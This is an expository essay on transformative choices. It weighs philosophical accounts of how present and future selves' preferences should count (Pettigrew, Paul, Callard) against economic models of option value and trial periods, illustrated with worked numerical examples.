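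Current preferences can be a poor guide to a distant future. In one of Pettigrew's examples, Erik's pension scheme offers him a trip to a white-knuckle theme park when he is ninety if he pays an extra £50 this month. He'd love the trip now but would probably hate it then, so paying seems silly. Isaacs can answer that Erik presumably wants, now, for his ninety-year-old self to have a nice time. But a man of twenty-five who despises cautious old people might have no such wish, and might spend everything he has so that he can't become one. He would be treating his future self badly. Parfit thought that future reasons have authority now, and that people who ground all reasons in desires struggle to explain this. Shemmer, in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, agrees in part, but thinks future reasons have this authority only sometimes.

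### Being glad afterwards

If your future preferences count for something, a natural rule is to choose whatever you'll be glad you chose. People often use it, as when someone who would rather watch a film goes for a run because she knows she'll be glad she did.

Harman's *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (2009) examines why choosing something because you expect to be glad of it can be a serious mistake. Pettigrew discusses a similar case, in which Deborah wants a baby but has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, the virus will have gone and so will the risk. She would rather wait. But if she conceives now, she'll love that child and be glad she didn't wait and have a different one. Her gladness would be reasonable, but expecting it is a very bad reason not to wait.

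Deborah will also be glad if she waits, because she'll love the child she has then. The philosophers Hare and Hedden call choices like this self-reinforcing, because people come to think that whichever option they took was best. The man's choice probably is too. If he signs up, he'll be pleased that he did, and if he doesn't, he'll still be singing on Thursdays and will be pleased about that. So a rule that lets him do whatever he'll be glad he did permits both options. Deborah's two options differ in that she prefers one of them now, before any love for a particular child has affected her judgement.

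Some choices instead lead to regret whichever option you take. Cheragh, another of Pettigrew's characters, has been planning a novel for five years. If she writes it, her literary standards will rise and she'll think the book wasn't worth the effort. If she doesn't, her standards will stay the same and she'll regret not having written a book that would have met them. Asking what she'll be glad of therefore doesn't help her decide.

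Another flaw is that being glad about a choice only means preferring it to the alternative, and people can prefer one of two things they hate. Pettigrew imagines a cafeteria with two menus. On the first, diners take a pill that makes them love lemon sorbet and love dark chocolate ice cream even more, and then they eat the sorbet. On the second, the pill makes them hate both, the sorbet slightly more, and they eat the chocolate ice cream. Diners who choose the second menu will be glad they didn't get the sorbet, while those who choose the first will wish they were eating the chocolate. The first menu is still clearly better, because those diners eat something they love.

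Krister Bykvist had a similar idea in his 2006 article *Prudence for Changing Selves*. He imagines someone who knows they will prefer being single if they marry and being married if they stay single. He thinks that how people would have felt about a life they never lead doesn't affect what is prudent for them, so this person should compare how they would feel about being married if they married with how they would feel about being single if they stayed single. In the same way, the man should compare his later satisfaction with the assistant against his later satisfaction with the choir. The woman should compare how the emulation would feel about its life with how she would feel about the rest of hers.

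This is an improvement on asking what people will be glad of, but it can easily justify giving up one's values. By this standard, if the man would be a bit more satisfied without the choir, he should let it go, however much he minds now. Someone living under a brutal government could likewise be better off learning to admire it.

### When approval afterwards is good evidence

Even if gladness can't settle whether a choice was good, it might be evidence. How strong the evidence is depends on how likely people are to be glad after a change that was bad for them. Suppose a change is good for half the people who undergo it and bad for the other half, by a standard they all accepted beforehand. If 90 percent of the first group and 30 percent of the second are glad afterwards, then out of every hundred people who change, 60 will be glad, and the change will have been good for 45 of them. Someone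 who is glad therefore has a three in four chance of having chosen well. Now suppose the change itself makes people approve of it, like Paul's imagined lobotomy, so that 90 percent of both groups are glad. Then 90 people will be glad, and the change will have been good for 45 of them. Someone who is glad has a one in two chance of having chosen well, the same as anyone else who changed.

Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised this problem for nudges, which are policies that steer people towards an option without forbidding the others, such as enrolling employees in a pension unless they opt out. One test of a good nudge is whether the people it affects judge that it made them better off. Pettigrew agrees with Paul and Sunstein that this test fails when the nudge changes people's values, since they may approve only because of the change. So the man wouldn't be much reassured to learn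 that nearly all long-term users of his assistant recommend it.

Later approval counts for more when it comes with reasons the earlier self would accept. If the woman who moved from Lisbon to Oslo says that her asthma has cleared up and that she can afford to visit her mother more often than when she lived nearby, her younger self would have cared about both. If she says she has learned that eating dinner at ten is vulgar, her younger self would have found that ridiculous. Similarly, the man should be impressed today if in five years he would say that he has finished a degree he had put off since his twenties, but not if he would say that choirs are a waste of time. People are good at finding respectable reasons for what they already like, so it helps if somebody can check the reasons, as the university can confirm the degree.

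People's satisfaction with a change is also better evidence when they can reverse it. In a country without divorce, few couples separate, whether or not they are happy. Where divorce is easy and many couples do separate, staying together is better evidence of happiness. Being able to reverse the change helps the man less, since he won't want to. He'd learn more by giving up the assistant for two months, whether he wants to or not, and rejoining the choir for that time. If he starts to enjoy it again, his indifference was partly a product of the assistant. If he doesn't, he has a little more reason to trust it, though two months may be too short to undo five years.

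The best evidence may come from people who have lived both ways, such as emigrants who came home or converts who lost their faith. They have judged the new life first with the new preferences and later without them. Many of them came back because the new life didn't suit them, so they aren't a fair sample, and neither are the people who stayed. But when both groups agree on something, such as that the winters are miserable and the work is better, their answer probably doesn't depend on either group's values.

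The woman can get very little of this. No one has become an emulation, and no one who did could come back. An emulation of her could at least give reasons she accepts now, such as being free of her back pain, but she would have to be scanned first to hear them.

### Giving each self a share

Pettigrew argues that every self should count. He compares a person to a university, which remains the same institution as its members change. The present self is like the current chief executive, who decides on behalf of past and future selves as well as itself. It should use its own beliefs about what will happen, since they are the best available. It should value each option by taking a weighted average of how much the selves who would exist if it were chosen would value the life they get.

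By the man's present preferences, life with the choir is worth 10 and life with the assistant is worth 4. By the preferences he would acquire, life with the assistant is worth 14. If he refuses, his preferences won't change, so life with the choir is worth 10 whatever weights he uses. If he signs up, he has to combine the 4 and the 14. Let w be the weight on his old preferences, between 0 and 1, which leaves 1 − w for the new ones. Life with the assistant then scores 4w + 14(1 − w), or 14 − 10w. That is more than 10 only if w is below 0.4, so he should sign up only if the new preferences get more than 60 percent of the weight.

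Both extreme views are choices of w. Isaacs in effect sets w at 1, which gives the assistant a score of 4. Someone who cares only about later satisfaction sets it at 0, which gives the assistant a score of 14. Most people would want a weight in between, and the answer then depends on which one they choose.

Pettigrew rejects giving equal weight to past, present and future selves because it makes selling out too attractive. A dissident, for example, can campaign, which will make the country slightly freer, so that all three selves value her life at 4. Or she can learn to love the regime, in which case her past and present selves value her life at 2 and her future self values it at 9. The averages are 4 and about 4.3, so equal weights imply that she should learn to love the regime, a conclusion Pettigrew finds monstrous. He also sees a milder version of the fault in someone who drops harmless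 values because others would be easier to satisfy. People would ask whether she ever really held the values she dropped.

He thinks the weights should depend on how closely each self is connected to the present one, which is Parfit's idea. A past self may deserve some weight because it made sacrifices that benefit the present self. Selves who share more memories, beliefs or values with the present self can also get more weight, but only the values relevant to the decision count. If the man will still love his sister and hate marzipan in five years, that doesn't give his later self more weight in the decision about the choir.

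This last condition prevents an absurd result. Suppose the man fixes w at 0.9, which seems very protective of his present values. An assistant that made him value life with it at 65 would still be the better choice, since 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 65 is 10.1. With a fixed weight, anything that made him enthusiastic enough about it would be worth having, even a drug that did nothing else. Pettigrew avoids this by giving less weight to a self with such extreme preferences, because it is further from the present one. His example is Fernando, who can commit now to giving a tenth of his pension to charity but knows that he'll want to keep the money when he retires. The more strongly he'll want to keep it, the less weight that future preference gets in his decision now.

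Pettigrew doesn't say how much weight a given amount of connection deserves, however, so two people with identical prospects could reasonably set w at 0.35 and 0.45 and make opposite choices. People's judgments of connection may also be biased. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports research in which people treated their morality and personality as most central to who they are, and regarded changes for the worse, or changes they didn't want, as the most drastic. If so, people will feel closer to the later selves they find appealing, and the weights will partly reflect the preferences they were meant to balance.

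Pettigrew notes that people usually choose careers when they are young, so most of the selves affected are in the future, and their combined weight can be large even if each counts for little. The woman is sixty and might live another twenty-five years if she refuses the scan, but an emulation might run for centuries, and its later selves could outnumber all the others many times over. She can limit their influence by giving hardly any weight to selves who remember her life only dimly, or none if she thinks they would be somebody else. The decision then depends on her view of personal identity, and she can't get that view from the average.

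### Whose 14?

The calculation treats the 14 and the 10 as measurements on one scale, but there is no obvious reason to think they are. As with the walker's numbers for the umbrella, the man can halve every number on the new scale without changing his preferences. The assistant is then worth 7 by the new preferences, and its score is 4w + 7(1 − w), or 7 − 3w, which is never more than 7. By this calculation, the man should now refuse whatever the weight, although nothing about him or the assistant has changed.

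Moving the zero point also matters. If we add 10 to every number on the new scale, the assistant is worth 24 by the new preferences and wins whenever w is below 0.7. This happens because the new self exists only if he signs up, so only that option gains. If the same selves existed whichever option he took, both options would gain equally and the added constant wouldn't matter. Pettigrew therefore has to fix both the size of a unit and the zero point.

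Isaacs has objected that the values of different people can't be compared without further information, and the same problem arises for one person at two times. Pettigrew goes through several ways of comparing a person's values across time. The simplest is to score the worst outcome the person can imagine at each time as 0 and the best as 1. But then Michael values a lemon ice cream more each time he imagines a worse form of torture, because the new torture is scored 0 and every outcome between it and the best gets a higher score.

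Another way is to look for things that someone values exactly as much after the change as before. In Pettigrew's example, Aneri can become a police officer or a conservation officer. She values making her own decisions, but police work would teach her to value conformity. Her taste for chocolate ice cream might not change in either job, but it still can't serve as a fixed point. She has to value a whole life with chocolate ice cream in it, and that life includes a job she would value differently after the change.

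Pettigrew's solution is to compare differences in value. Suppose that before the change the man valued life with the choir at 10 and life with the assistant at 4, a gap of 6. Afterwards he may be able to judge that the value he places on life with the assistant has risen by an amount equal to that gap, which puts it at 10 on the old scale. A second comparison of this kind, about a different life, fixes the rest of the new scale. Pettigrew calls the equal differences matching intervals. Neither self has to judge by introspection how strong a desire is in absolute terms.

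The method is clever, and people do say things like "I've gone off him as much as I once preferred him to his brother". But only the later self can make the comparison, by remembering how much the choir used to matter, while the earlier self needs the result and has to predict it. The size of the rise can also decide the choice. If the man's estimate rises by 6, the assistant scores 10 − 6w, so it can at best tie with the choir. To get the 14 that made signing up look possible, the rise would have to be 10. It's hard to believe anyone could reliably tell a rise of 6 from a rise of 10 in memory, let alone in advance. Even if he can't work out the answer, he can use the average to see what he would have to believe to justify signing up.

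### Are later selves other people?

Paul made this difficulty one of her two objections when she reviewed Pettigrew's book in 2022. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says she pointed to research on how people with disabilities judge their own welfare, which suggests that such comparisons are hard to make. Her other objection is to Pettigrew's whole approach, which borrows from the theory of how groups should decide and so treats a person's later selves as third parties whose interests have to be balanced. Paul thinks people's future selves should be fully part of them, and that losing this connection is what makes transformative choices hard.

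A childless woman can imagine her present self with a baby, much as she might imagine being in a friend's position. But Paul thinks she can't imagine the baby from the point of view of the mother she would become, who has a mother's preferences. She may know what that mother would want, as she knows what her neighbour wants, without being able to imagine wanting it as the mother would.

Pettigrew can reply that nobody balances interests with strangers in this way, since his weights depend on shared memories, beliefs and values, and people share far more of these with their own later selves than with anyone else. That answers part of the objection. But members of a group normally exist before they vote, while a transformative choice determines whether one of the voters ever exists. Suppose the woman's calculation gives the scan 11 and refusing 10. She could accept every number and still ask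 why she should give up the rest of her life for somebody who would enjoy the life that replaced it. An average can be a fair compromise between selves without being in the interest of the self who has to choose. The objection has less force in the man's case, because he will have no trouble recognising himself in five years, though he may disagree with some of what he used to think.

According to the encyclopedia, R. A. Briggs gives priority to the preferences a person actually has over those they would have had on a path they didn't take, and gives present preferences no special status over future ones. For Deborah, that means the love she would have felt for a child she never conceived doesn't count. Her present wish to avoid the risk of cancer is actual whichever option she takes, so it can count in favour of waiting. The man's present love of the choir is also actual on both paths, but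 his later indifference is actual only if he signs up, so before he chooses he can't appeal to it as a fact about himself that he ought to respect. The emulation's contentment is likewise actual only if the woman has the scan, and if she refuses, she doesn't wrong a self who never exists. But Briggs's distinction doesn't determine how to weigh the two sets of preferences once both are actual, as they would be if the man signed up.

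### Growing into a value

Agnes Callard, whose 2018 book *Aspiration* the encyclopedia also describes, thinks that people often change their preferences gradually and on purpose. Someone who wants to appreciate wine can't yet taste what connoisseurs taste, and she knows she has only a vague idea of what is good about it. She still has a reason to go to a tasting class. Callard calls this a proleptic reason, meaning that it is provisional and points to a value the learner hopes to grasp better as she goes on. Parenthood can work like this too. Many people spend years reading, talking and thinking about children before they decide to have one, so the decision is one moment in a longer change.

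Callard's account is attractive because the earlier self wants to have the later self's preferences. The wine student's later tastes have some authority over her now because she is trying to acquire them. Pettigrew's Giang is in the same position with Gail and her jokes. The account also explains why people admire someone who learned to love opera but are uneasy about someone who had that love installed overnight, even if the two enjoy opera equally.

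Aspiring to a value doesn't show that the value is worth having, since people can work for years at becoming snobs. Aspirants may also find out halfway that they don't want what they have been working towards, although people who change gradually have more chances to notice this than people who change all at once.

The man isn't aspiring to anything when he subscribes. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, notes that changes in values can be gradual, and can come from outside forces or have no particular cause. The loss of the choir would be a change like that. If the man wanted to become better organised and used the assistant to help, Callard's account would support that part of the change, since he could check along the way whether being organised was as good as he had hoped. It wouldn't support his growing indifference to his friends, which he never wanted and wouldn't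 be looking out for.

For the woman, aspiration would mean gradually coming to understand what is good about being an emulation. The wine student learns by drinking a glass, thinking about it and deciding whether to have another. The woman can read about emulation for years and talk to everyone else who is tempted, but the scan doesn't let her try it in small steps.

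## Economic models: what waiting is worth

Someone who can't settle whose preferences should guide a decision can often postpone it, and economists have a theory of when waiting is worthwhile. The theory assumes that she can put a number on every outcome and will want the same things afterwards as she does now. She is uncertain only about how things will turn out, and she may learn more about that by waiting.

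### A nurse with an offer

Suppose a nurse in Leeds can emigrate to New Zealand, but she would have to sell her house and could never afford to come back. She wants to keep nursing somewhere with better weather, and she'll still want that after she moves. She doesn't know whether the authorities there will recognise her qualification. If they do, the move is worth 60 to her. If they don't, she'll be stacking shelves far from her friends, and the move is worth −50. Staying in Leeds is worth 0. She puts the chance of recognition at 0.6.

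Going now is worth 0.6 × 60 − 0.4 × 50 = 16. That is more than 0, so if she has to choose today between going and staying for good, she should go. But suppose the authorities will rule on her case in a year, and the offer will still be open. If she waits, she can go after a favourable ruling and stay after an unfavourable one, which is worth 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 0 = 36. The option value is the difference, 20. She should wait if everything she gives up by spending the year in Leeds is worth less than 20.

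News is often less reliable than an official ruling. Suppose she can only ask a lawyer, who is right 80 percent of the time, whether the correct answer is "go" or "stay". There is a 0.48 chance that he correctly says "go" and a 0.08 chance that he wrongly says it. If she follows his advice, waiting for it is worth 0.48 × 60 − 0.08 × 50 = 24.8, so the option value falls to 8.8. If the lawyer is right only 60 percent of the time, the option value falls to 0, because going would still be slightly better than staying even after he advised against it, and she would go whatever he said. On these figures, his opinion is worth waiting for only if he is right more than about 64 percent of the time. The option value is also 0 if no news is coming.

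The offer may also disappear. If there is a 10 percent chance that the scheme closes during the year, waiting for the official ruling is worth 0.9 × 36 = 32.4, about twice as much as going now. Waiting is better as long as the risk of closure is below 20/36, or about 56 percent, and waiting has no other drawbacks. With a lawyer who is right 80 percent of the time, the limit is about 35 percent.

She can treat the risk of dying during the year the same way, though this makes waiting look a little worse than it is. If she were going to die within months, going now wouldn't do her much good either.

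### From wild land to factories

Economists first worked out the value of waiting for decisions about land. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, asked when a society should build on a wild place that it can't restore. Michael Hanemann later clarified what their result measured. *Investment under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) reduces the argument to two periods.

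Let d₁ be 1 if the society develops the land in the first period and 0 if it doesn't, and let d₂ be the same for the second period. Development is permanent, so if d₁ is 1 there is nothing left to decide. B₁(d₁) is the net benefit in the first period. B₂(d₁ + d₂, θ) is the net benefit in the second, where θ stands for whatever is unknown now and becomes known before the second period's decision. E means the average over the possible values of θ, weighted by their probabilities. The value of leaving the land alone for now, and then choosing with full knowledge, is

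V̂(0) = B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}].

A planner might instead leave the land alone for now but fix the second period's decision in advance, by comparing averages. That is worth

V*(0) = B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}.

The option value is V̂(0) − V*(0), the expected maximum minus the maximum of the expectations. It can't be negative, because someone who picks the better option after learning θ does at least as well in every case, and therefore on average, as someone who fixed on either option beforehand. (This is a case of Jensen's inequality.) For the nurse, the expected maximum is 36 and the maximum of the expectations is the larger of 0 and 16, so the option value is 20. The option value is zero when the same option is best in every case, because learning θ wouldn't change the choice.

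Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, used the planner's method. He and Arrow called the missing amount "quasi-option value" because other economists were already using "option value" for a different quantity that depended on people's dislike of risk and could be negative. The nurse doesn't have to dislike risk to prefer waiting for the ruling before she gambles.

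The model also gives a reason not to refuse permanently. In an example from the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a society that waits may learn that its forest holds valuable genetic material. Keeping the forest is then worth 320 in total, while waiting and then clearing it is worth 140. If the material turns out to be worth little, keeping the forest is worth 60 and clearing it is still worth 140. A society that had promised never to clear it would get only 60. When waiting is free, deferring is never worse than refusing permanently, because the chooser can always refuse later.

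Option value isn't always the biggest consideration. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues, who found that uncertainty justified keeping more forest, but mattered less than correctly estimating ordinary values, such as what the forest is worth to the rest of the world. Those values depend partly on what people will care about later. Beltratti et al. (1998) point out that future generations may value nature more because they understand it better, or less because they have grown up in a more artificial world and like it. In that case the forest's value may change during the wait, rather than only becoming better known, and the assumption of fixed preferences begins to fail.

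Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed a similar theory for companies in a 1994 book. In their basic model, a firm can spend money it can't recover on a factory that will make one widget a year for ever. Suppose the factory costs £1,000 and a widget sells for £100 today. Next year the price will rise to £150 or fall to £50, with equal chances, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10 percent, the factory's sales are worth £1,100 on average, so building now makes an expected profit of £100.

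If the firm waits and the price rises, the factory will be worth £1,650 and the profit will be £650. If the price falls, the firm won't build. With even odds, the expected profit from waiting is £325, which is worth about £295 today. So the firm should wait, even though it loses a year's sales. Dixit and Pindyck compare its position with holding a call option, which is the right to buy a share later at a price fixed now. Building uses up the option, so they count the lost option as one of the costs of building.

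*Investment and Hysteresis* (Dixit 1992) uses this idea to explain why firms delay investing until prices are well above their costs, and why existing firms often carry on through long periods of losses. Much of this inertia is rational, and it may also be rational for someone to put up with a few bad years in a country or career she could never return to.

Fisher argued that the two theories are equivalent. When he put the benefits of land into the factory model, the option value again equaled the expected maximum minus the maximum of the expectations. The option to postpone is valuable only because the firm can learn something and then act on it.

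Traeger (2013) disagrees in *What's the Option?*, which extends a 2005 result by Mensink and Requate. He says that Arrow, Fisher, Henry and Hanemann measure what the news is worth to someone who waits, whereas Dixit and Pindyck measure the net gain from waiting. If waiting a year costs the nurse nothing, both figures are 20. If it costs her something, the news is still worth 20, but the net gain changes. At a cost of 5, she gains only 15 by waiting. At a cost of 25, she should go now, and Dixit and Pindyck's figure is 0. Traeger is right about the difference, but both methods lead to the same decision when used properly. For a personal choice, it seems clearer to keep the value of the news separate from the cost of waiting, since people are often sure of one and vague about the other.

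### What has to be true

*The option value of life* (Burri 2021), a paper about the choice to go on living, lists the conditions under which waiting has a positive option value. One is that the chooser can postpone the decision, which Dracula's midnight offer doesn't allow.

The step also has to be at least partly irreversible. If the nurse could come home at any time and be as well off as if she had never left, she might as well go now. The easier the step is to reverse, the less she gains by waiting. If coming home after a bad ruling left her only 10 worse off, instead of 50, going now would be worth 36 − 4 = 32 and waiting would gain her 4. She would probably lose more than that by spending another year in Leeds.

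By this standard, the man with the AI assistant gains nothing by delaying, because he can cancel whenever he likes. That would be good advice if his preferences were going to stay fixed, but the forecaster has told him that he won't want to cancel. These models assume that people never stop wanting to undo a mistake.

Finally, waiting has option value only if the outcome is uncertain, the chooser expects news that will reduce the uncertainty, and she can reconsider when it comes. The woman considering the brain scan could wait for news about how often the procedure fails. But she can't learn what life as an emulation is like except by becoming one, so waiting to find out has no option value.

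In Burri's own example of a choice that meets all the conditions, a student finishing a PhD is thinking of buying a £1,000 laptop. There is a 50 percent chance that a consulting firm will offer the student a job that starts in a month and comes with a laptop. Without the job, the student will stay in academia and get £5.84 worth of use a day from the new laptop for three years. The firm will reply within four days. Buying now has an expected profit of £2,285, so it is the better choice on a simple calculation, but it is common sense to wait for the firm's answer.

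Burri reaches the common-sense conclusion that waiting is better, and puts the gain at £302. But she counts some of the lost use twice, by leaving it out of the benefits of waiting and then subtracting it as a cost. If we count it once, waiting is worth about £2,686 and the gain rises to about £401, which strengthens her conclusion.

### Why only bad news counts

The economist Ben Bernanke proved in 1983 that the case for waiting depends on possible bad news and hardly at all on good news. Burri calls this the bad news principle. The result seems odd because a large possible gain looks like a reason to hurry.

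The nurse's figures show why it's true. Waiting is worth 20 more than going now because it avoids a 0.4 chance of losing 50. If the ruling is good, she ends up in New Zealand either way, so waiting a year makes no difference as long as the delay itself does her no harm. If the ruling is bad, waiting saves her from a harmful move. If the good outcome were worth 600 instead of 60, going now would be worth 340 and waiting 360, so the gap would still be 20. But if the good outcome stayed at 60 and the bad one fell from −50 to −80, going now would be worth 4 and waiting would still be worth 36, so the gap would grow to 32.

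The same reasoning applies to the laptop. If the student buys it and then gets the job, a month's use is worth about £175, so the loss is £825. Waiting avoids a 50 percent chance of that loss, which is worth £412. But if the job falls through, the student also loses four days' use by waiting, which reduces the benefit by about £12 on average. That leaves the corrected figure of roughly £400. *Irreversible Investment* (2008), a book chapter on firms, similarly finds that the return needed to justify an irreversible investment rises with the probability of bad outcomes.

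The principle needs some care when waiting could mean losing the chance. Suppose again that there is a 10 percent chance of the scheme closing during the year. With a good outcome of 60, the nurse should wait, since waiting is worth 32.4 and going now is worth 16. With a good outcome of 600, waiting is worth 324 and going now is worth 340, so she should go. In that case, she should wait only if the chance of closure is below about 6 percent. A larger good outcome doesn't change how much she gains from the news, but it increases how much she stands to lose if the scheme closes.

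A possible bad outcome is a reason to wait only if waiting would reveal whether it will happen. The nurse may also fear that she'll be lonely in New Zealand, and that may be a good reason to refuse, but waiting for a ruling on her qualification won't tell her whether she'd be lonely there.

### Marriage as an investment

Dixit and Pindyck suggested that their approach might apply outside business, for instance to marriage. Marriage is expensive to undo, and people usually learn more about each other by waiting. But Burri says they only speculated briefly about this, without a model. Other economists have since tried to work out how the approach applies.

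Strobel (2003), in *Marriage and the value of waiting*, assumes that single people want as much "pizazz" as possible, and that everyone's pizazz goes up and down unpredictably. In the model, single people should marry only when a prospective partner's pizazz is high enough relative to their own. The partner generally needs more pizazz than they have if couples gain little from sharing a household, but can have less if couples gain a lot. People miss out on these gains while they wait, so the larger the gains, the less choosy they should be.

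Filoso (2009), in *Divorce and the Option Value of Marital Search*, tested the idea on marriages in Italy, where a law passed in December 1970 let people divorce and remarry after five years of legal separation. Option value theory predicts that people would then marry sooner, because a mistake had become easier to undo. But people could now also be left by their spouses, so they might search longer for someone who would stay. Filoso analysed the life histories of 5,814 Italians and found that, as option value theory predicts, the law shortened the search for a spouse, mainly for women.

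The evidence is only moderately strong. Filoso compared Italians before and after the law, and much else was changing in Italy around 1970. He controlled for time trends, education, jobs, religion and family background, but he had no comparison group that the law didn't affect. He also cites a study by Allen and colleagues, who found that people married slightly later in US states that adopted no-fault divorce. Both findings can be right, since Americans in those states could already divorce by agreement, whereas Italians could not divorce at all before the law.

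Surveys also suggest that people will pay for the chance to decide later. The OECD describes research in which Corrigan and colleagues estimated how much less people would pay to improve the water in Clear Lake, Iowa, if they had to commit now instead of waiting a year to learn more about the benefits. The difference was more than 75 percent of the total amount people were willing to pay. The sample was only 158, and such answers don't show that people value waiting correctly. In experiments, people often pay more to keep options open than the options are worth.

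### When deferring is a mistake

*Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* (MichaelA, 2023) argues that delaying to keep options open can be better than acting now only if the chooser will be better informed later or the action itself will have become more valuable. If neither is true, the nurse who waits a year will have lost that year and will face the same decision with the same information.

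A change can become more valuable without any news about the individual case. Suppose the woman considering the scan uses the nurse's figures, with a 0.4 chance that it goes badly. If engineers will cut that chance to 0.2 within a year, the scan will then be worth 0.8 × 60 − 0.2 × 50 = 38 instead of 16. She has a reason to wait even though she won't learn anything more about how her own scan will go. Someone who is waiting only to feel ready should ask what would produce that feeling. Some people become surer by talking to others or by reading, and that counts as news. If they have already done both and nothing has changed, another year is unlikely to help.

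Expected news often arrives late. Suppose the nurse loses 8 for each year she stays in Leeds. If the ruling is certain to come this year, she should wait, because waiting gains her 20 and loses her only 8. But if the authorities have said "next year" four times running, and she repeats this calculation each time, she may wait until she retires. She should allow for the chance that the ruling doesn't come. If she thinks the probability of a ruling this year is below 0.4, waiting gains her less than 0.4 × 20 = 8, and she should go.

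Opportunities can close before the news comes. If the scheme ends in six months and the ruling is due in twelve, waiting for the ruling means refusing, and the nurse has to compare 16 with 0. The woman considering the scan might have an illness that gives her a 60 percent chance of dying within the year. If she uses the same figures and believes that the emulation would be her, waiting for conclusive news is worth 0.4 × 36 = 14.4, which is less than the 16 she gets by going ahead now. With a 50 percent chance of dying, waiting would be worth 18 and she should wait. When the two options are this close, a small mistake about the risk can reverse the answer, so she may reasonably feel that the model gives her little guidance.

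Delay can also have permanent effects. The OECD gives the example of climate policy. Putting off expensive emissions controls avoids spending money that can't be recovered if the controls turn out to be unnecessary. But if warming is real, it continues during the delay, and some of the damage is permanent. So the fact that spending on controls is irreversible doesn't settle whether to wait for better science.

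Many personal decisions are like this. A couple who put off having a child may find that they no longer can. The nurse might have a ten-year-old son who would settle easily in a new school now, but would find it much harder to leave his friends at fifteen. If the ruling will take five years, waiting is better than going now only if the move would still be worth more than about 27 of the original 60 by then, since 0.6 × 27 is just over 16. If she mostly wants to move so that her son can grow up in New Zealand, she should go now, even though there is a 40 percent chance that she'll regret it.

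## Economic models: trial periods, and choices that alter the chooser

The nurse in Leeds can wait for a ruling on her qualification, but she can only find out whether she'd be lonely in New Zealand by living there. The theory of waiting assumes that information arrives by itself, and that the person who acts on it still wants what she wanted before. Trying something out can provide information that waiting never would, but it can also change the person who judges the result.

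### When only acting brings the news

Arrow and Fisher's argument favours delaying development, because a society that leaves land wild can still develop it later. Freeman (1984), in *The quasi-option value of irreversible development*, considered the case where people can learn what development is worth only by doing some. The value of information is then a reason to develop some of the land.

Suppose the people of a town could clear a forest for farming. Clearing it is worth 60 to them if the soil is good, and −50 if the soil is poor, because they'll have lost the trees for nothing. They think the chance of good soil is 0.4, so clearing the whole forest is worth 0.4 × 60 − 0.6 × 50 = −6. Waiting gains them nothing if they can't judge the soil until they've farmed it. But they could clear a tenth of the forest first. If crops grow, they clear the rest and get the full 60. If crops fail,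 they stop, having lost only 5. This plan is worth 0.4 × 60 − 0.6 × 5 = 21.

Miller and Lad (1984), in *Flexibility, learning, and irreversibility in environmental decisions*, made the same point independently. In their Bayesian approach, people start with a probability and revise it as they observe things, and what they learn can depend on what they do.

Fisher and Hanemann (1985) replied in *Quasi-Option Value: Some Misconceptions Dispelled*. They agreed that if people can get the information only by developing, the case for some development is stronger, and thought this too obvious to need algebra. But they doubted that developing is often the only way to get the information. An oil company may have to drill to find out whether there is oil off the coast of California, but biologists can look for medicinal plants in a forest without felling anything. In my town's case, a soil survey might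 be enough.

They also asked how much development it takes to learn something. Freeman assumed any amount reveals everything, in which case the town should clear the smallest plot it can. Clearing a hundredth of the forest would raise the plan's value to 23.7. Fisher and Hanemann thought a larger first step might be best if a small one teaches people little. Graham-Tomasi (1993), in a survey also called *Quasi-Option Value*, added that people often learn more by conserving than by developing.

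The nurse can ask the same questions. She can learn about rents and hospital shifts from other emigrants without moving. A week's holiday would show her the beaches, but not what it's like to spend a wet July there with nobody to ring. Suppose she has her favourable ruling and is unsure only about loneliness. She thinks she has a 0.4 chance of settling. Settling is worth 60 to her and being lonely −50, so moving for good has an expected value of −6. Staying longer in Leeds won't give her any reason to change these figures.

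Now suppose a hospital in Auckland offers her a three-month contract, and she can rent out her house while she's away. The trip will cost her 3. Among people who would settle, 80 percent enjoy the first three months, and among people who wouldn't, 30 percent do. Her chance of enjoying them is therefore 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.5. If she does, the probability that she'd settle rises to 0.32/0.5 = 0.64, and staying is worth 0.64 × 60 − 0.36 × 50 = 20.4. If she doesn't, the probability falls to 0.16 and she should go home. The trial is worth 0.5 × 20.4 − 3 = 7.2, even though its result is far from conclusive. It is also reversible, and it gives her information she could never have got by waiting.

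If the nurse is going to try New Zealand, she should probably do so soon. Models of irreversible investment usually assume that information arrives on its own, but the economist Murto studied firms that can pay for information and have to choose when. A firm benefits from postponing the payment, but may find out that the information would have been more useful earlier. If the nurse would love it there, she'll benefit more from finding out at thirty-five than at fifty.

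The town's first tenth was a permanent loss, but a small one. Few personal changes can be made in small parts like this, and having a child or undergoing the brain scan can't. So people usually need a trial that they can undo completely, and for some changes there isn't one.

### A trial that changes the judge

Three months in Auckland probably wouldn't change what the nurse wants very much, but some trials change people's preferences more. Suppose a forty-year-old teacher is thinking of entering a convent, which lets newcomers live there for a while before they take vows. She wants peace, a sense of purpose, and to stay close to her sister's two children. By her present preferences, convent life is worth 60 if it gives her all this, and −50 if she loses touch with the children and stops thinking for herself. She puts the chance of the good outcome at 0.4, so committing outright has an expected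 value of −6. If she had to choose now between committing and refusing, she'd refuse.

A trial would lower her payoff by 3 and show her whether the life would be good or bad for her. She should stay if it is good and go home if it is bad, and she is free to leave. But after months of prayer and routine, she may notice that she hasn't rung the children since Easter and find that she doesn't mind. This unwillingness to return leads her to stay even if the life is the bad one, and she then ends up with the −50, judged by the preferences she had when she arrived.

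Let p be the chance that a trial of a bad change leaves her unwilling to return. The trial is worth

0.4 × 60 − 0.6 × p × 50 − 3 = 21 − 30p.

If she's certain to judge the convent as she would now, p is 0 and the trial is worth 21. If p is 0.5, it's worth 6. At 0.7 it's worth nothing, and above 0.7 she should refuse both the trial and the vows. At 0.9 the trial is no better than committing outright, because she'd almost certainly stay whatever she found.

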